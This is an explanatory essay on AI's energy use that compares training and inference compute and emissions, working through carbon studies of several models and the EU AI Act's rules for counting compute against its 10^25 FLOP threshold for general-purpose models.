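# Does the Shift of AI's Environmental Burden from Training to Inference Carry Over to Training-Compute Thresholds?

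## Training, inference and what a compute threshold is for

Training is the one long computation that produces a large AI model, and inference is the many short computations involved in using it. Both run on similar chips and use electricity, so anyone estimating a model's effect on the climate has to decide which to count. Lawmakers deciding which models to supervise face a similar choice, and so far they have mostly counted training.

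*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025), a review of work published up to October 2025, found that carbon research had also traditionally concentrated on training, but that attention was moving to inference as services came to handle billions of requests a day. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, states that inference became the dominant source of operational emissions, which come from running the machines rather than manufacturing them, once companies deployed AI systems at commercial scale.

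The law still focuses on training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on taking office, required reporting above 10^26 operations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls this approach "a governance of training" and finds no obligation tied to inference in either instrument or in the UK's emerging code of practice.

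Carbon accountants who looked only at training found that they were missing most of the emissions from popular models, and corrected their estimates. Regulators who look at training compute are not necessarily missing most of the danger, because emissions add up across users and skill at a hard problem does not. A model that has answered a billion easy questions has emitted a lot of carbon but is no better at the next question than it was at the first. However, spending far more computation on a single question often produces a better answer. Whether the carbon argument carries over to training-compute thresholds therefore depends on whether the inference compute is spread across many questions or concentrated on one.

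### How a model comes to be

A language model uses a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts for the governments behind the AI safety summits, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the parameters to reduce its prediction errors. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of processors for weeks or months and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond as users would want. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the procedure rewards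 good attempts and penalises bad ones.

After training, the parameters stay fixed and people use the model, which is called inference. This was the less interesting stage until a few years ago, when developers trained models to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before answering, and found that longer reasoning solved harder problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training.

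### Counting operations

The unit in the laws is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It measures the amount of computation, while the figure chip makers quote, FLOP per second, measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that rate for a week.

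Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent estimate, because the size of the model and the amount of text nearly settle the matter. The standard rules come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs this forward pass as well, and then a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which adds 4N. For a model trained on D tokens:

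- training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP
- inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token processed

Many current models route each token through only some of their parameters, and for those models N is the number of parameters active for a given token.

Carbon modellers use the same two estimates. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a tool for predicting the carbon footprint of language models, uses 6ND for training and 2N per token for inference to calculate energy use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give 6ND as one way for a company to check whether it has reached the Act's threshold. Carbon modellers count the tokens processed in inference as well as training, while the threshold covers only training compute.

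A hypothetical reference model has 100 billion active parameters (N = 10^11) and is trained on 15 trillion tokens (D = 1.5 × 10^13). Its training compute is 6ND = 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, ten percent below the EU threshold. Another 1.7 trillion training tokens would put it over. At inference, each input or output token takes 2N = 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The model's inference compute therefore equals its training compute after 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens, which is 45 trillion, or three times the number it was trained on.

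These figures are rough because Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with context length. They could safely do so because they worked with 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, a conventional model with 100 billion parameters and 80 layers would use as much compute on the dropped term as on the counted one at around 120,000 tokens of context, so 2N per token can seriously underestimate the compute used for long documents and long-running agents. The estimate is still accurate enough to compare quantities that differ by factors of a thousand or a million, as most of the comparisons below do.

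### Inference for everyone, for one problem, and for training

Total serving compute is all the inference a model performs for all its users over its lifetime. If the reference model handles 100 billion tokens a day for a year, it performs 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four fifths of its training compute. This is the quantity behind the carbon finding. Pistillo and colleagues note that for widely deployed systems it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

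Inference per task is the compute used on one problem, whether by a single call to the model or by many copies working together. If the reference model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning about one mathematics problem, it uses 10^16 FLOP. A hundred copies doing the same would use 10^18 FLOP, about one nine-millionth of the training compute. A user can increase inference per task a hundredfold without noticeably changing the model's annual emissions, and without changing its training compute at all.

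The amount of inference compute worth using varies widely from task to task. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that one can use a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on an intuitive one, whereas a tenfold larger pre-training run raises the cost of every task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* fits this. It plots the fewest tokens any observed agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, and shows that tasks which take people longer also need larger token budgets. An evaluator who caps the budget will therefore tend to cut off the longest tasks first and may conclude that the model can't do them.

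Inference during training is inference that a developer runs to produce data, or attempts at problems, from which a model then learns. Suppose the developer has the reference model make ten attempts at each of ten million problems, at 5,000 tokens an attempt, and then trains on the best. Generating the attempts takes 10^23 FLOP, a little over one percent of the original training compute. Serving a customer involves the same kind of computation but leaves the model unchanged, whereas training on these attempts alters its parameters and so benefits everyone who uses it afterwards. Whether such inference counts as training compute depends on the rule, and the EU's rules count some of it.

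### Why regulators picked training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. The quantity has to be a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. They care about the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from a model that helps people build weapons or break into computer networks, but nobody can measure that risk directly.

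The case for using training compute as a proxy begins with scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and measuring their loss, a score for how badly each model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers divide compute well between model size and data, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. This trend was smooth over many orders of magnitude. Lower loss also tends to go with better performance on real tasks, but task performance improves less smoothly than loss. As Pistillo and colleagues recount, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

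Training compute also has practical advantages. A developer plans the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so it can estimate training compute before the run begins, and a regulator can ask for precautions while there's still time to take them. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure from its billing records without seeing the data or the design of the model. Training compute is also much harder to manipulate than a score on a known benchmark, because with a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model.

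Cost also limits which developers a threshold covers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, which keeps most universities and small companies out of scope. Their estimates use a chip rental price they call optimistic and leave out staff and all computation except the final large run, so developing such a model costs a good deal more. On the figures they cite, the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms.

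Of these reasons, the correlation with capability has weakened most, while the practical advantages are as strong as they were. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning then used around one percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They granted that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they thought the extra measuring was impractical because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The advice was sensible for the models of the time, but it is harder to defend now that developers put so much of their effort into reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, first author of the scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*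 (2026) that pre-training loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. The best-established link in the chain from compute to risk thus covers a shrinking part of what makes a model good.

### A first filter

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler propose using it as an initial filter. They call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Under their proposal, a company that crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration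 and go further only if it does. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same position from a legal perspective, describing the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" that needs regular updating.

Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that direct capability tests track risk more closely than training compute does. But developers can run these tests only after they have paid to train the model. The tests are also costly and lack a common standard, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a known benchmark. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also far harder than showing that it has one. Running the full set of tests on every model would be a poor use of evaluators' time, so regulators need a cheap filter to choose which models get them.

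EU practice mostly follows this design. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced models and should be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

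A compute threshold can stop a harmless model, whose developer then has to do some testing and paperwork, or it can let a dangerous model through unexamined. Inference might make the second error more common. Ansari argues that inference scaling, agent software and the compression of models onto consumer hardware have together made the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but still keeps the thresholds as a pre-screen. These positions are consistent, because a pre-screen can tolerate a loose relationship between compute and capability as long as few models below the threshold can do what worries regulators about the models above it.

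Total serving compute would be a poor basis for a regulatory threshold, even if it is useful in carbon accounting. A carbon accountant can add up the electricity at the end of the year, but a regulator who wants precautions in place before release has to act before anyone knows how many people will use the model. Heim and Koessler rule out the number of users as an initial filter for that reason. Inference compute per task has a different problem. Ord notes that the present framework regulates dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them. Training compute fits that framework because it is a fixed property of the model, whereas whoever runs the model decides how much inference to spend on each task.

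## GPT-3 and ChatGPT: when emissions from use overtake emissions from training

*Reducing the Carbon Impact of Generative AI Inference (today and in 2035)* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a service like ChatGPT would emit 12,800 tonnes of CO2 in a year. That is 25 times the emissions from training GPT-3, the OpenAI model that the paper assumes ChatGPT was running.

They started from an estimate of 1.6 billion visits to ChatGPT in March 2023 and assumed five queries per visit, or about 11 million requests an hour. They tried a range of prompts and got answers averaging 185 words. For each word, they assumed five passes through GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, with two FLOP per parameter in each pass. An Nvidia A100 running at half its rated speed would need 2.07 seconds per request. They allowed 0.428 kilowatts per processor, which includes its share of the rest of the server,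 and added 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. The total is about 0.27 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Finally, they spread the requests over eight cloud regions on three continents, applied each local grid's hourly carbon intensity for 2022, and added a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

The five queries per visit are a guess, and at one query per visit the ratio would fall from 25 to 5. Two other inputs look about four times too high for a like-for-like comparison, but they nearly cancel. Chien and colleagues assumed five passes through the model per word, which overstates the compute for inference, because a model like this normally makes one pass per token, or about 1.3 per English word. They also used a published training figure that comes to 2.24 million A100-hours. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP,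 and A100s running at half their peak speed would do that in about 560,000 hours. Correcting both inputs gives a ratio of about 27. The headline figure is therefore reasonable for the traffic they assumed, though it depends on that traffic lasting a full year. They calculated that with as many visits as Google's search engine had, a year of inference would take 1,386 times as much processor time as training.

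Before ChatGPT existed, large technology companies had already noticed that inference used a large share of their machine-learning resources. Google researchers reported in 2022 that inference took 60 percent of the company's machine-learning energy and training 40 percent. In 2021, Meta put inference at about a third of its machine learning's carbon footprint, and Amazon's cloud division has put it at 80 to 90 percent of demand for machine-learning computing. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) cites all three figures. They aren't directly comparable because they measure energy, carbon and computing demand respectively, and they cover all the machine learning each company ran, including translation and recommendations. For language models alone, Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may take more than 90 percent of the computing.

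Luccioni and colleagues measured how much electricity 88 individual models used per thousand queries, across ten kinds of task. A thousand text classifications took 0.002 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on average, a thousand short pieces of generated text took 0.047, and a thousand images took 2.9. The researchers also obtained the training energy for four models in the BLOOMz family. The smallest would use as much energy answering queries as it had in training after about 200 million queries, and the largest, with seven billion parameters, after about 590 million. The answers in these tests were only one to twelve tokens long, so a chatbot writing several paragraphs would reach that point after fewer queries. But the researchers ran queries one at a time, which uses more energy per query than a busy commercial service would.

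### What companies have disclosed since

Google published the most detailed figures in August 2025. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered Google's own machines and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. This figure covers the AI chips, their supporting processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic, and the data centre's cooling and power losses. It excludes external networks, users' devices and all training. A narrower boundary centred on the active AI chips, like those used in most earlier studies, would give 0.10 Wh for the same prompt. The paper's carbon figure includes emissions from manufacturing the AI chips. It is also "market-based", meaning that it credits Google for the clean electricity it buys under contract, regardless of how the local grid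 generates its power.

The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give total yearly energy use. A small share of very long requests could account for much of the energy and hardly change the median.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025 without explaining what it covered. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 0.3 Wh, a tenth of a widely quoted 2023 figure of 3 Wh. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to a more realistic assumption about the length of answers, and also to newer chips and a model with fewer active parameters. Altman's and Epoch AI's figures are both close to the 0.27 Wh implied by Chien's model, but this is partly luck because the language models and chips were so different.

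The French developer Mistral AI reported emissions over the whole life cycle of its model Large 2. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts them at 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent by January 2025, after what the company describes as 18 months of use. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant added 1.14 grams. Both figures include server manufacturing. They also use the carbon intensity of the local grid, which makes them stricter than Google's on that point. Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the analysis, identifies electricity for training and inference as the main source of emissions in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), and warns that data on hardware manufacturing are poor.

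Mistral did not say how the total divides between training and use. TechSpot reports that training and use together produced 85.5 percent of the emissions, a figure easily mistaken for the share of training alone. At 1.14 grams each, about nine billion answers would account for half of the 20,400 tonnes. Only Mistral knows whether Large 2 had generated that many. The company proposes requiring developers to publish the impact of training and of an answer, but keeping disclosure of the ratio of total inference to the whole life cycle optional.

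In 2026 Microsoft researchers took a different approach, which Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, describes as a bottom-up framework. They estimate energy from the power a server draws, the tokens it produces per second and the number of requests it handles at once under realistic conditions. Mytton objects that the earlier disclosures use different boundaries, workloads and units. Google's figure also leaves out training, Altman's has no stated scope, and Mistral's total combines training with use. Outsiders therefore still can't tell from a company's disclosures whether use of a widely used commercial model has overtaken training.

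### The break-even point in FLOP

Serving T tokens takes 2NT FLOP and training on D tokens takes 6ND, so use overtakes training in FLOP once T exceeds 3D. This threshold doesn't depend on the model's size, N, because the compute per token is proportional to N in both training and use.

The reference model breaks even after 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, counting both question and answer. At 100 billion tokens a day, that takes 450 days. A model that reasons at length breaks even after fewer answers because each one uses more tokens. At 50,000 tokens a problem, it takes 900 million problems.

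GPT-3's break-even point was much lower, at 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion it was trained on. At the traffic in Chien's model, ChatGPT would have generated that many in about two weeks. Developers have since trained on far more text. Meta went from about one trillion tokens for its first Llama models to 15 trillion for the third generation, partly because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. That raised the break-even point from about three trillion tokens to 45 trillion. A 25-fold ratio calculated for GPT-3 is therefore a poor guide to a newer model unless use has grown as fast as training data.

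### Why energy and carbon cross at a different point

Electricity use is not proportional to FLOP, mainly because chips tend to be less efficient at inference. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one. One fetch can serve many users at once, but when only one user is waiting, the chip draws a good deal of power while doing little arithmetic.

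In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds the open OLMo models, so they had power data from the training runs. They ran each model on a single Nvidia H100, sent it 2,400 chat prompts at different rates, and calculated how many requests it would take to match the carbon emissions of the final training run. Each request came to about 450 tokens, so the T = 3D rule gives a prediction to compare with their results. The last four columns are in billions of requests.

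| Model | Training tokens | Predicted by 3D | All requests at once | 8 per second | 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | 20 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 27 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 1.05 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6 trillion | 37 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 1.9 |

On a fully loaded chip, the rule is accurate to within a factor of two. At one request a second, inference carbon overtakes training carbon 20 to 45 times earlier than inference FLOP overtakes training FLOP. A large commercial service should be closer to fully loaded, because it has a strong incentive to keep its chips busy. But it also keeps spare machines running, and Morrison and colleagues counted only the chip's power during active inference.

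Efficiency gains after release delay the point at which emissions from use overtake emissions from training. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, while the energy Google had already used for training stayed the same. Multiplying the energy per prompt at launch by two years of traffic would therefore badly overstate inference's share of the total.

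The electricity grid can matter as much as the chips. The developers of BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, trained it in France on a grid that emits 57 grams of CO2 per kWh, compared with 429 grams for GPT-3. If a company trained the reference model on BLOOM's grid and served it from GPT-3's, with equal energy per FLOP, emissions from use would overtake emissions from training after six trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. Chien and colleagues found that sending each request to the region with the cleanest available power would cut the emissions of their ChatGPT-like service by 35 percent, with almost no added delay.

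Cooling makes less difference. In the data centres these studies describe, overheads add 10 to 20 percent to both training and inference. The manufacturing emissions attributed to each depend on how long it ties up the hardware. Chien and colleagues spread 318 kilograms of CO2 per processor over three years, and Morrison and colleagues spread 463 kilograms over four. Time a processor spends idle between requests counts towards inference's share, which again makes inference look worse in carbon than in FLOP.

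A training run has the same FLOP count in France as in Texas, and on old chips as on new ones, so none of this affects a threshold set in FLOP. That suits a law meant to identify a kind of model, but it would be a serious defect in a carbon account.

### Models for which training still dominates

BLOOMz-7B shows how far a model can be from break-even, the point at which emissions from use match those from training. Reaching it would take 590 million queries. People had downloaded the model about 606,000 times by November 2023, so each download would have had to lead to nearly a thousand queries on average. Some surely did, but many people download a model only to try it briefly.

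In July 2026 researchers at Amazon worked out how the balance changes with traffic. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, took a frontier model whose training used about 45,000 megawatt-hours. Their results give the following shares of emissions for use, with training making up the rest. The first column of percentages counts only the final run as training, and the second adds the research before it:

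| Requests per day | Use's share, final run only | Use's share, research included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6% | 1% |
| 100 million | 37% | 11% |
| 2.5 billion | 94% | 75% |
| 10 billion | 98% | 92% |

On these figures, emissions from use equal emissions from training at roughly 170 million requests a day if we count only the final training run, and at about 800 million if we include the research. Even the lower number is heavy traffic, so the claim that inference dominates holds only for a few extremely popular services. Because those services emit the most, inference can account for most of the industry's emissions even if most models emit more in training than in use.

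The second column of percentages matters because most published figures leave out failed runs, small-scale trials and abandoned designs. Morrison and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to report emissions from this development work for a language model. Their final runs emitted 312 tonnes, development added 159, about half as much, and manufacturing the hardware added another 22. The final runs were therefore about two thirds of the total, though Bashir and colleagues give their share as half. For BLOOM the final run was 37 percent of the project's emissions, and for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch, only 4 percent. Moshi would therefore need 25 times as much use to match the emissions of the whole project as to match those of the final run alone.

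### How the accounting can change a figure tenfold

To include training in the emissions of one request, an accountant has to divide the training emissions by the number of requests the model will ever answer. Both numbers leave a lot of room for choice. For BLOOM, powering the working processors during the final run emitted 24.7 tonnes. The total rises to 39.3 tonnes with idle servers and shared infrastructure, 50.5 with hardware manufacturing added, and 123.8 with the rest of the project. The number of requests depends partly on how long the model stays in service, and Bashir and colleagues found that companies had kept frontier language models in service for between 13 and 25 months.

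Suppose a model with BLOOM's training emissions answered a million requests a day. Each request's share of those emissions would be 0.03 grams with the narrowest accounting boundary and the longest service life, but 0.31 grams with the widest boundary and the shortest life. Both calculations are valid, although their results differ tenfold for the same model and traffic.

Another choice is whether to count requests at all. A one-word classification and a 4,000-token conversation each count as one request, though the conversation takes several times as much computation. Bashir and colleagues put the variation from this source at 6 to 25 times, and conclude that two defensible reports on the same model could differ more than a hundredfold. For openly downloadable models, it is also unclear who should report training emissions. If every company that runs a Llama model counts Meta's training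 emissions in full, the same emissions are counted thousands of times. If they all leave the reporting to Meta, those emissions may not be reported at all.

A training-compute threshold avoids the worst of these difficulties because it applies to total training compute, so nobody has to forecast how long the model will last or how many people will use it. Regulators have still had to decide what counts as training.

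### Where the companies' computing goes

Use may dominate the emissions of popular models, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent more on computing for research and development (about $5 billion) than for inference ($1.8 billion). The estimate is ultimately based on documents shown to investors that September, so it relies on projections for the final quarter. It also leaves out the OpenAI models that Microsoft ran for its own products.

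The balance then shifted quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's cloud bill for that year at $16.3 billion, so OpenAI spent about $8 billion on inference, more than four times as much as the year before. Anthropic still spent more on research than on inference in 2025, about $4.1 billion against $2.7 billion, according to Epoch AI.

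This is good evidence against saying that inference dominates AI computing in general, at least up to 2025. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model. A research budget also covers experiments and work on later models, some of which are never released. Epoch AI believes that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such work rather than to the final training runs of released models. It estimates that GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT for much of that year, took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At the $7 million per 10^25 FLOP that Heim and Koessler calculated, the final run cost between $7 million and $35 million. That price is optimistic, but even if it were three times higher, the top of the range would be about 6 percent of what OpenAI spent on inference in 2024. GPT-4o very probably accounted for a larger share of the inference than that. So a company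 can use most of its computing for research in the same year that its best-known model uses far more computing in service than it did in training.

Training-compute thresholds apply to each model separately, so the relevant comparison is between training and use of a single model. For a model as popular as GPT-4o, the carbon accountants are right that training accounts for a small part of its lifetime compute.

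### Adding use to the threshold

Suppose a regulator counted the compute from a model's use as well as its training, as carbon accountants do with emissions. The reference model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. It would cross that threshold after another 10^24 FLOP of use, which is five trillion tokens, or fifty days at 100 billion tokens a day. By the break-even point, when use has taken as much compute as training, its total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

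After fifty days of use, the model has the same parameters it had at launch. Each exchange of 1,000 tokens still uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and nothing computed for one user is available to the next. If the model could not plan an attack on a power grid at launch, fifty days of use have not given it that ability.

The difference is one of arithmetic. A model's total emissions are a sum:

E = E(training) + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

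with one term for every request. Each new request makes E larger. The model's chance of solving problem number i has a different form:

pᵢ = f(W, cᵢ)

where W stands for the parameters and cᵢ for the compute spent on that problem. The other n − 1 requests don't appear in it. More training can change W, and a more generous user can raise cᵢ, but more customers do neither.

Wide use does not by itself make a model more capable. Users may discover, weeks after release, a way of asking that gets a much better answer. That is a good reason to keep testing a model after release, but the model had the same ability on the first day. A developer may also collect users' conversations and train on them, which does change the parameters, but the compute for that belongs in the training count. A popular model can also do more total harm than an equally capable but obscure one, because more people rely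 on it or misuse it. A regulator worried about that could count users directly instead of converting them into FLOP.

Suppose two companies host identical copies of the reference model, and one processes 100 billion tokens a day while the other processes a million. Under a rule that added serving compute to training compute, the first copy would cross 10^25 FLOP in fifty days and the second in about 13,700 years. Yet a client who wanted help with a weapon could get the same answer from either copy.

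## The EU AI Act: which computation counts towards 10^25

The EU's threshold excludes serving compute, so it applies equally to both copies of the reference model. It does include some inference, because a developer who uses a model to write private training data must count the compute used to write it. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the number. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of what belongs to training, and the European Commission set out the details in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules and does so according to its own reading, so a developer near the threshold has good reason to use the Commission's counting method.

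### The presumption

A general-purpose model has systemic risk under the AI Act if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, and its criteria include the number of users.

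Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that, with enough inference per task, it performs as well as the best models available. The model arguably has high-impact capabilities, and if so, its provider must meet the extra obligations immediately. But the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission. Under the Commission's guidelines, that duty currently arises only when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or when someone makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to find the model on its own or receive an alert from its scientific panel. So the legal definition could cover a model that owes its strength to inference, but the duty to notify depends on training compute.

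Providers have to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts then, not when training ends. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold must keep monitoring its compute.

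### How a provider can contest it

A provider that seeks an exemption has the burden of proof. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark scores, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's design and training data and how they expect it to use tools and long contexts. It takes into account how far the total exceeds 10^25, which should make the argument easier at 1.05 × 10^25 than at 10^26. It doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because in its view a model with filters still poses the risks the filters are meant to reduce.

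The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that rises as models improve. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A new model that used as much compute but was no better than GPT-4 would be far from the frontier today, so its provider would have a strong case for exemption even though its training compute was about twice the threshold.

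Benchmark scores are hard to rely on here because they depend on how much inference compute the model uses per task. The guidelines set no inference budget for the tests, so a provider could submit scores from runs that use little compute and make its model look less capable than it is. The Commission can reverse an exemption that rested on incomplete or misleading information, but it would first have to find out how the model performs with a larger budget.

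### What goes into the total

Recital 111 covers the computation used for anything a developer does before deployment to make a model more capable. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produced). From this the Commission derives the general rule that all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities counts. The annex to the Commission's guidelines applies the rule to particular cases.

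| Computation | Counted? | Reason or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Yes | It updates the parameters directly |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Discarded samples count too |
| Training models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | This covers merging, averaging and starting from existing weights |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
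| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn |
| Training reward models, which score a model's attempts | No | The annex gives no reason |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | The annex gives no reason |

The rule on discarded samples matters because developers often generate far more data than they use. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation used to generate all 100 counts, since the developer needed them all to find the best 10.

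Carbon accountants have good reason to include failed runs and experiments, since those use electricity too. The Commission accepts that such work can lead to better models but doesn't count its compute when it helps only through lessons that people learn. This seems right for a threshold, because one lesson may improve several models and there is no obvious way to divide the compute among them. A model also isn't more dangerous just because its developer's earlier attempts failed.

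The exclusion for distillation is harder to defend. Suppose a parent model with 500 billion active parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer uses it to generate one trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 10^24 FLOP, and keeps them private. The developer then trains a student model with 20 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens, including those solutions, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, although it learned from a model trained with five times the threshold. The student may be much weaker than its parent, but its FLOP count doesn't measure that difference.

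The exclusion for public data could also create a loophole. Read literally, it would let a developer lower its compute total by publishing the synthetic data it generated. Competitors could then train on that data, which would probably deter most developers from publishing their best data.

These rules for synthetic data apply only when a provider is checking whether its model has systemic risk. The guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and providers count towards it only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A model can exceed this lower figure without being general-purpose, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

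### Working out a total

A model might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data.

| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Private synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The model exceeds the threshold by 5 percent, and only because the compute used to generate the synthetic data counts. If the developer kept one sample in ten and only the kept samples counted, the data would add 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, under the threshold. If the developer had used someone else's public synthetic data, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24. Another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of evaluations and failed experiments would not count towards the total.

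If this model has 100 billion active parameters, like the reference model, it can generate five trillion tokens with 10^24 FLOP. That computation adds a tenth of the threshold to the model's total if the tokens are generated as private training data, but nothing if they are generated for customers. The chips do the same work in both cases, and a carbon accountant would record about the same emissions.

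Customer conversations can make this distinction unclear. If a developer later trains on its model's past answers, those answers count as private, model-written text, and the Commission's general rule might require the developer to include the inference that produced them. But the developer used that compute to serve customers and would have used it anyway. The annex doesn't address this case. A popular model can produce five trillion tokens within weeks, so including that inference could determine whether a model trained on those answers crosses the threshold.

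### Changes after release

The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of one life cycle, and tells providers to monitor their compute throughout. Counting therefore continues after release, even though Recital 111 refers to computation before deployment. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider later added 6 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

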